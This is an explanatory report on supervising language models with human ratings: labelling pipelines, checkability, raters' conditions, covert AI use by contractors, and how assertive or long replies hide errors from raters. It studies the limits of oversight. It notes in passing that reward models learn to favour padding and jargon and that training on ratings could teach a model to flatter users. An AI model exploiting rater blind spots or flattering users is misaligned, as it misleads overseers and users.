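# Supervising AI with human ratings when raters cannot check the answers

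## What a labelling pipeline is and which judgements in it can be checked

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. This alone does not make it follow instructions, so developers train it further, and much of that training relies on people's opinions of its outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to train the first model to produce outputs that people would probably prefer. The labelling pipeline is the process that turns outputs into data for training or testing a model. Somebody shows an output to a rater, the rater judges it, and somebody checks the rater's work.

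All of this assumes that the rater can tell a better output from a worse one. That assumption is safe for a limerick that fails to rhyme, but often unsafe for a tax calculation based on a repealed rule, and the label looks the same in both cases.

### Where the method and the term "scalable oversight" came from

The early worry was that thorough evaluation would take too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug then scores as well as one that cleans. The paper uses "scalable oversight" for the problem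 of getting good behaviour when the real objective takes too much time or money to evaluate often.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train a system with little human judgement. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A reward model trained on their choices then supplied the reward, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same approach as a general way to train systems for jobs without a score, and it already discussed tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, put ratings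 at the centre of commercial language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors to rank outputs. Those contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Meanwhile the meaning of "scalable oversight" drifted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) first presents it as a way to save human effort, then adds that it becomes a matter of safety once a system is intelligent enough that people could not tell whether it was deceiving them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Later papers use both senses. *Open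 Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) refers to limited resources and bandwidth, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) to verifying outputs efficiently, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) refers to a weaker overseer and a stronger system. The distinction matters because money can buy more hours from raters or experts, but this helps only as long as there are experts who know enough to check the answers.

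### One task through the pipeline

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. For each prompt, such as a question about why a piece of code returns the wrong totals, two different models from a set of 17 each write a reply. Three to five annotators independently read the conversation and both replies. Each chooses one of seven options, which range from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and include "Neither response is valid", and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators for code need work experience in software engineering, and those for science and mathematics need a relevant degree. They may search the web to check facts but may not consult a language model.

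For quality control, the team next converts each choice to a score from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If any annotator picked "neither", the team discards the sample. Otherwise it keeps the three scores that agree most, discards the sample if those three are more than two points apart, and rounds their average. Scores of 2, 2, 3 and −1 would become a 2. This removes careless clicks, but it would also remove the −1 if it came from the one engineer who noticed that the second reply crashes on an empty file. Wang and colleagues take large disagreement as a sign that either the task was too subjective or some annotators missed something important, and the filter does not distinguish between the two.

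The surviving labels train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred replies tend to get the higher number. In the last stage, the model intended for users writes replies to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, without anyone needing to read them. For InstructGPT, the contractors' rankings covered 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that a cheaper AI judge stands in for human oversight because human oversight costs too much to apply to every action. It also warns that the AI judge will be less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the system it judges.

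Ratings are also used to test a model after training. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by their labelers' preferences, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. A rater's mistake during training can become part of the model's behaviour, while a mistake during testing hides a fault that is already there. If the same sort of people do both jobs, they make the same mistakes, and a model that has learned to give wrong dates confidently will be rated well for them. Ouyang and colleagues also used a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is decent evidence that the model was not merely fitted to the quirks of the 40 original labelers, but it is no evidence against an error that both groups share.

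### Four grades of checkability

Here, a judgement is checkable if someone can establish whether it is correct by a test, a source, a proof or an observed outcome, with the time and money available to the pipeline. How checkable a judgement is can therefore change with those resources.

Some judgements are easy enough for anyone to check in minutes. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors clips lasting one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to answer. A similar judgement about text is whether a reply kept to two paragraphs, as the user asked. If two raters disagree, a third can count the paragraphs.

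Other judgements can be checked only by an expert with enough time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and returns a yes or no for each law the company might have broken. Leaving aside laws whose application lawyers would dispute, correct answers exist, and a lawyer with two free weeks could find most of them. A rater without legal training could not, and neither could a lawyer with twenty minutes, so a pipeline that relies on such raters cannot check these judgements, even if they are checkable in principle.

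An experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggests how easily raters can end up unable to check answers. Participants had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader should be able to answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Working without help, four of the five participants got 49% right. The fifth got 89%, and the team excluded that person from the results because the experiment required people who could not do the task. On specialised exam questions, where participants were limited by knowledge instead of time, the weaker group got 57% right and the stronger group 84%. The groups were tiny, and participants were answering questions instead of rating answers, but someone who gets half of the questions wrong is in a poor position to grade a model's answers to them.

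Resources can also make a judgement easier to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares annotators who saw only the conversation and two replies with annotators who could also use search engines and leading language models. Labels from the second group raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points, whereas written notes on the task raised it by 1.1. This suggests that NVIDIA's ban on language models lowers label quality, although a rater who relies on a model may simply be passing on that model's opinion.

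A third grade consists of judgements that only later events can settle. Leike and colleagues mention the release of a new gene into an existing ecosystem. InstructGPT's developers met a more ordinary case when they had labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They stopped because the judgement required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Sometimes waiting for the outcome is unacceptable because it could mean letting someone get hurt. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, who worked on both projects, gave the example of judging whether an AI agent's actions harmed a person.

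Other judgements are matters of taste, where the rater's preference is itself what the project wants. *HPSv3* (2025) collected preferences between generated images, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair in the main dataset and no fixed standard for a right answer. A label of this kind can't be false in the way a claim about tax law can, but it can come from people whose taste the project didn't mean to copy. *HPSv3* required annotators first to match the reference verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from a set that professional artists had judged.

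Most real replies mix the grades. Advice about a medicine may be warm in tone and short enough but name the wrong dose, and the patient may or may not recover. The rater combines all of this into one preference, so there is reason to resist a common way of describing preference data.

 

*Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that correct labels for preferences often do not exist, since preferences are subjective. This is true of the warm tone, but there is a correct dose, even though the pipeline does not have it. Anyone who treats both as subjective will record a rater's mistake about the dose as a preference for the wrong dose.

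### Why checking may be easier than producing

A system that learned only from human demonstrations would have trouble getting much better than the people demonstrating. Ratings seem to offer a way past that limit. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not perform it, such as doing a backflip. Leike and colleagues assume more generally that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where this holds, people can supervise systems somewhat better than themselves. They can also train assistants to help with the evaluation, use those assistants to supervise a stronger system, and repeat the process.

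The assumption rests partly on everyday experience, since reviewers assess research papers they could not have written, and partly on an analogy with computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone can quickly verify a proposed trip by tracing it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are similarly harder to solve than to check, which is the conjecture that the classes P and NP differ.

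Leike and colleagues make an exception for questions with very few possible answers. Verifying a bare "yes" is about as hard as working out the answer, as with the model that returns one bit per law. They argue that the advantage returns if the user also demands an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This seems right for a mathematical derivation but is less obvious for the company records, where a tidy explanation can cite six documents and leave out the seventh.

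The analogy is also weak because anyone who has traced a round trip knows the answer, and few replies to a prompt come with such complete evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower asymmetry. Confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout may be infeasible, while checking one alleged error in it is often manageable. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer in which critics find no error may still be wrong. Checking is therefore easiest for a rater who already knows where to look, and a rater shown only two outputs usually doesn't.

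### Where the argument weakens

Omissions are the clearest example of an error that is hard to check for. To notice that a summary of a contract leaves out the termination clause, a rater has to read the contract, which is much of the work of writing the summary. One missing clause is enough to show that a summary is incomplete, but confirming that it is complete requires checking the whole contract. Overlooked omissions also matter for training. Leike and colleagues warn that if an evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the trained system may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

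Ratings can go wrong because the prompt itself contains a false premise. Suppose a prompt asks why a treaty that never existed collapsed. If both replies explain the collapse, a rater who shares the user's belief will pick the better explanation, and the reward model will learn from that choice. In NVIDIA's pipeline, a rater who knows the treaty is fictitious can mark both replies invalid, but the sample is then dropped from the dataset, so the reward model learns nothing from it. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still failed to detect false premises.

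The argument is harder to sustain for long agent runs because they produce so much work to review. An agent here is a model that takes many actions in a row, for example editing and running code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a proper review means reading every changed branch, reconstructing what the code should do, running the tests and comparing the result with the task, which takes far more work than clicking "approve". It cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, which people still review, but notes that the figure doesn't show how thorough the review is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which the share of work that people can verify falls towards zero if agents' work grows with computing power while human oversight stays bounded. This result follows from the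 model's assumptions and is not a measurement. There is little direct evidence, and nearly all the oversight studies that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws on predate agents that work for long stretches.

Finally, some errors are visible only to someone who knows the whole field. Bowman and colleagues note that language models have absorbed much medical research, including research that is out of date or debunked. A reply could match a published paper in every sentence and still recommend something that doctors abandoned years ago, and reading the text carefully would not reveal this. Leike describes two usual ways to find out whether raters got a hard case right, which are trying the answer out to see what happens and paying someone who knows more. He expects both to stop working eventually, the first because many questions have no good outcome test, and the second because at some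 point there will be nobody more knowledgeable to hire.

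## Who rates AI outputs and under what conditions

Hiring raters who know more helps only if they get tasks that suit their knowledge and enough time to check the answers. AI developers leave much of this to outside vendors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, some of which hire through subcontractors. There is no reliable public count of the workforce. Someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimated that Google alone has up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025).

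*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, released in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, has some of the most detailed figures on raters' conditions. Between April and July of that year, the two organisations surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They piloted the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The questionnaire, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, was open to adults in the United States who had worked with data for AI systems in the previous six months, including content moderators and people who rate search results as well as people who rate chatbots.

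The survey respondents were not a random sample, and the questionnaire's introduction states that the results should help worker organisations "build worker power". People with complaints had more reason to respond. The percentages describe the 160 respondents and may not hold for raters in general, but the individual accounts are decent evidence that the practices they describe exist.

### Recruitment

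Even with unlimited time, raters can check only what their knowledge allows. Developers now buy a lot of specialist knowledge. The Turkish news site bianet describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that supply AI developers with coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to write prompts and grade outputs. Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

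Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. An AI avatar first interviews candidates on these platforms by video. It assesses the technical depth of their answers, but also their filler words, pace and enunciation, supposedly as signs of logical thinking, so a pharmacologist who speaks slowly might do badly. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the people accepted are good at finding errors.

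Hiring experts also achieves little if the vendor then gives them work outside their field, where they are laypeople. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, but for all but one task it gave this worker the same work as people without advanced degrees.

### Instructions

In September 2026, the technology outlet 404 Media reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of generated replies. According to one instruction guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style.

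A contractor can judge a response's warmth by reading it, but checking its accuracy may require research, and the contractor has to guess the user's intent because the user isn't there to ask. The dashboard sometimes includes a summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for, which should help. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information, and acknowledges that the filter can remove too much. If it deletes the name of the user's country, for example, the contractor may no longer be able to tell whether advice about a visa is correct.

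Instructions also determine what raters do when they know they can't judge an answer. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic contractors who rated Google's Gemini could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, quotes the new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

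Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because it asked raters to rate only the parts they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether a model's answers are accurate to the material it was given.

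The reply is reasonable about format, since someone who knows nothing about engineering can tell whether an answer about a roof beam is well organised, though not whether the beam will hold. But this becomes a problem if the rater's view of the layout affects a single score for the whole answer. A separate score for accuracy, or a rule for using the raters' notes, could prevent this, but Google's statement mentions neither. Averaging the ratings doesn't help much if the raters all lack the same knowledge, since ten people who like a tidy answer will give it a high average. If the ratings only measure performance, as Google's statement suggests, such mistakes would hide Gemini's faults but not directly train the model to have them.

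AWU-CWA and TechEquity described the new Gemini rule nine months later and did not say it had been reversed. Raters elsewhere have similar complaints. Some told The Guardian that they had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge, according to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*.

Training could make up for some missing knowledge. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. Some 46% said they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training at least several times a week, and another 37% said this happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The report says 87% are "regularly" assigned such tasks, but this appears to count everyone who did not answer "never". The 46% figure is closer to the usual meaning of "regularly" and is still high.

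Raters need instructions that stay the same long enough to learn. An AI fact checker in Florida described instructions being revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Changing criteria can produce inconsistent labels even from raters who understand the subject well.

### Time and pay

Many vendors set an average estimated time for each task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of these felt the times were often too short for accurate work. A third said they escalated or skipped tasks every week for this reason. One Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could be three hours long. The worker could take ten minutes but would be paid for only five. A former Outlier worker had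 to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text in about five minutes.

Five minutes leaves a rater little time to check answers. At the reading speeds in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a person can read roughly 800 to 1,700 words in that time, so reading two 600-word replies could take all of it. An expert rater would help with errors they recognise on sight, but not with those that require opening a source or running the code.

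Payment rules have the same effect. On some Outlier projects, a rater who exceeded the maximum time lost the task and all pay for it. bianet reports a similar case from 2026, based on the account of one anonymous communications expert working for an unnamed platform. The client drastically cut the time for each task, and the worker received no pay for assignments that ran over. Meanwhile, the project's workforce tripled, and the worker's hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over the last two weeks.

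The platform Mindrift pays workers for each accurately completed task instead of by the hour, according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation. This discourages careless work only if someone can tell which tasks were completed accurately. If nobody has time to check a task, Mindrift pays for whatever the reviewer believes is right.

Two-thirds of the AWU-CWA and TechEquity respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A rater who skips a difficult prompt may therefore lose income, even where the instructions allow skipping.

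Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Specialists may earn considerably more, but published pay figures for OpenAI's projects conflict. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports more than $50 an hour on some assignments, while People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* reports up to $50, and both accounts are second-hand.

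Raters who earn a high hourly rate may still have too little time to check an answer thoroughly. Suppose a developer wants 40,000 comparisons, each rated by three people who earn $50 an hour. Wages come to $500,000 if each judgement takes five minutes and $3 million if it takes thirty, excluding the vendor's fee. If a developer advertises only its raters' expertise, readers can't tell how much time it paid for per judgement.

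### Permitted tools and covert use of AI

Tools can make answers faster to check. A rater with a search engine can look up a date in seconds, and one who can run code can find out whether a program crashes. Most developers don't publish detailed rules on tools, but some projects have strict rules on language models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. It bars these reviewers from using AI to review or to write comments, including Grammarly, a writing aid, and AI translation. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit experts from using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

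There is a good reason to ban raters from using chatbots. If three raters put the same question to the same chatbot, the pipeline records the chatbot's answer as three human judgements that agree. But the ban also deprives honest raters of help that might have let them check answers they can't check alone. Some pipelines deliberately give raters AI assistance and can then allow for its influence, which they can't do if raters hide it.

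Many contractors apparently use AI anyway. One told Cox that people do so "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects said people had lost their jobs over it. Another source admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

The documents and interviews are credible evidence that the rule exists and is enforced, partly because Mercor confirmed both for its own projects, but they are poor evidence of how often contractors break it. Contractors see some colleagues' work and a Slack channel full of suspicious examples, but they have no count of honest work. One internal document mentions projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, but it does not give the number who broke the rules. Neither the documents nor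 the interviews can show how many AI-made judgements passed review, or whether those judgements made any model worse.

Studies of crowd work have estimated how many workers use language models, mostly in writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an early estimate from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used such models for open-ended questions.

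Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred had used crowd workers to collect free-text answers, and 44 of these reported seeing answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. A single suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to say yes, so these figures don't measure how many workers cheat. They may miss cases that researchers didn't notice, but researchers already worried about the problem were also more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

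Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those took precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Fewer disabled copying and pasting, and a determined worker can get around that block by retyping the question. When they suspected AI use, more than half excluded the affected answers, while 13.6% kept them without special treatment.

These findings apply to ratings only indirectly. The usual clues to AI use were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Raters who only click on the better of two replies produce no text to examine, and if they paste both replies into a chatbot, wait a plausible few minutes and copy only the verdict, there is very little to detect. Pipelines that require a written justification, as NVIDIA's does, give reviewers text to inspect, although the rater can ask the chatbot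 to write that as well.

### Review by other contractors

Review could correct some of these problems if the reviewer had more knowledge, time or evidence than the rater. According to Cox, part of a reviewer's job on OpenAI's projects is to look for covert AI use by raters. Reviewers are told not to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in the document, and not to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs better. They are to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very quick work.

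The ban on detectors seems sensible, because Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text. But people who suspect a rater of using AI can also be wrong, and keeping their reasons secret makes it harder for an honest rater to contest a mistake. Speed is an ambiguous sign in an industry that presses people to work fast. Fast work may come from a chatbot, a careless rater, or a specialist who recognised the answer at once.

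A reviewer could correctly conclude that a person had rated an answer without AI and still miss that the person had approved a false claim. Catching that error requires knowledge of the subject. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer who lacked it had marked their work down. The worker could appeal, but said that managers often advised workers to raise their average with more good work instead, because appeals took so much labour. Raters in that position have a reason to give the answer that a typical reviewer would expect.

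Vendors also use test tasks for quality control. A Telus worker described weekly tests and training that covered only ordinary cases. A good score on ordinary cases shows that a rater is paying attention, but it is weak evidence of how they handle difficult ones. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to reach 97% accuracy with guidance documents that didn't cover the range of AI replies they saw every day. Only 14% of survey respondents found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear.

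Some raters do not try to be right. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and whom Cox does not tie to OpenAI, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. That may be true when several people rate the same pair independently, because the others can outvote one saboteur. If only one person rates the pair, the bad label goes into the data unless a reviewer notices it, and on a hard question a sabotaged choice can look just like an honest mistake.

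## How fluent writing affects ratings

An honest rater who has five minutes and no way to check a claim still has to pick a reply. The rater can see how long each reply is, how confident and technical it sounds, whether it has headings and lists, and whether it agrees with what the rater already believes. The rater may be tempted to use these signs to answer an easier question, which is which reply sounds more knowledgeable. The pipeline then records the answer as a judgement of which reply is better.

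Judging an answer by its fluency and terminology works fairly well with people, because someone who can explain a tax rule fluently and in the right terms has usually studied it. A language model can write just as fluently about a rule that no longer exists, so these signs are weaker evidence that its answer is accurate. Preferring a style does harm only when the style doesn't correlate with accuracy. For example, if longer replies were more accurate, a rater who always picked the longer one would do quite well.

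### Assertiveness and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some outputs, they added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use long words and technical terms, or to write as if for a child. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

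These are the results for factual errors, leaving out outputs that refused the task:

| Style of output | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers missed most factual errors even in ordinary outputs. If every error they marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious outputs but only about one in eleven in assertive outputs. They marked the fewest errors in assertive outputs, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in cautious outputs. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious outputs contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

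The sample was small. If the researchers divided the 300 outputs evenly among the five styles, 24.6% is about 14 outputs and 12.5% is about six or seven, so chance could explain some of that difference. The researchers also annotated the outputs themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they describe their annotations as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

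Technical vocabulary had a weaker effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors about as often in complex outputs as in simple ones, but rated the complex ones slightly higher for quality. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex outputs, so a rater who trusted those outputs more would not have been badly misled.

Crowd workers missed some errors that take no outside knowledge to spot, such as repetition in a product description. In assertive outputs, they marked repetition 1.2% of the time, while the researchers found it 10.5% of the time. An authoritative tone may therefore make raters read less critically, as well as making claims they can't check seem more plausible.

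Raters may also give little weight to the errors they do notice. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors and another to score quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an overall score can hide them.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

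Readers can prefer a long reply without believing it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read questions from specialised exams and trivia quizzes, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

In the main experiment on style, the team kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Each version was written at three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Because the answer was the same throughout, the extra words couldn't make it more likely to be right.

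Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

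The wording of the answer also had a strong effect. Participants trusted "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more, and "I am sure" most. Trusting hedged answers less is sensible if the writer hedges when in doubt, but the researchers assigned the hedges in this experiment, and the models' default explanations conveyed little of their real doubt. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the default explanations scored only about 0.6.

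The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the exam questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A rater choosing between two explanations of unfamiliar physics is in much the same position, although the models are now old and the participants were not comparing replies.

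### When people prefer the plainer reply

People don't always prefer long and technical writing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to tone it down. They paired these two versions, so both replies had been rewritten and ideally differed only in that feature.

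Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features and had to justify their choices in writing. The pairs for vagueness used specialised questions about language technology, and three of the researchers judged those. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

People chose the longer reply in 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%, leaving out ties. The reward models scored the longer reply higher in 60.1% of pairs and the one with more jargon higher in 47.5%. The reward models disagreed with the researchers on vagueness more than half the time. However, the reward models and people favoured the more structured reply about equally often, the reward models in 89.5% of pairs. People were roughly evenly divided on replies that agreed more with the user.

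The result for length is less certain than it looks, because the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one in six of those pairs. The majority votes still clearly favoured the shorter reply. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also found that voters on a Reddit forum for academic advice tended to prefer shorter and less formal comments.

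Raters' taste cannot fully explain why reward models favour padding and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of this preference in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one reply had list formatting, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the controlled pairs. In ordinary data, the reply with more jargon may also have more substance. If a rater chooses it for its substance, the label doesn't record why, and the reward model may learn to reward jargon instead.

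The bias can therefore arise or grow when a model learns from labels, even if the raters had good reasons for each choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected it by training the reward models further on pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled reply was labelled as worse. This reduced the preference for longer replies from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure. The extra training brings the reward models closer to people's preferences, but people can still prefer replies that are factually wrong.

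Outside controlled pairs, raters often prefer longer replies. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant, and visitors compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened a reply while trying to leave its content unchanged, whereas an ordinary long reply may answer more of the question, and stronger models may write longer replies. Once Huang and colleagues accounted for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, length no longer had a clear effect in the first round, but it did in the second.

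People may also like a model's polished writing more than they trust it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer a language model's paraphrases of scientific texts to the human originals, mainly because they found the paraphrases clearer and more exciting. They were more divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human version and others the paraphrase.

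### Where lay raters and experts differ

A reply can be pleasant to read and contain no false statements, yet still do something a specialist would want to know about. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. The study distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened or who was to blame.

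Both roles produced more soothing than the default. The friend's replies contained more endorsement and less reframing, and the therapist's showed the opposite pattern. Suppose someone writes that a colleague ignored them because everyone at work hates them. The friend might agree that the colleagues are cruel, while the therapist might ask, in an equally kind tone, what else could explain the colleague's behavior.

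The team then showed 90 of the replies to 94 adults without clinical training, who rated their helpfulness from 0 to 4. The default replies scored 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, with no detectable difference among them. The same adults also completed a nine-item checklist that covered soothing, reframing and endorsement separately. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme had independently marked some of the replies. Both had found a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught it in 18 of them.

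With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement, at 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test included only cases where both agreed, which were probably clearer, so lay raters might miss more of the subtle ones. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since someone whose landlord cheated them may be right to blame the landlord. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether the replies harmed anyone. The experiment is good evidence that helpfulness ratings can fail to reflect a real difference in content, but weaker evidence about which reply is better for the person.

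These raters, like those who judged flattering replies for Bharadwaj and colleagues, were reading replies addressed to a stranger. Neither study tests how people rate a reply that agrees with their own opinion. Users who click "thumbs up" are in that situation, and it is the one in which training on ratings could teach a model to flatter.

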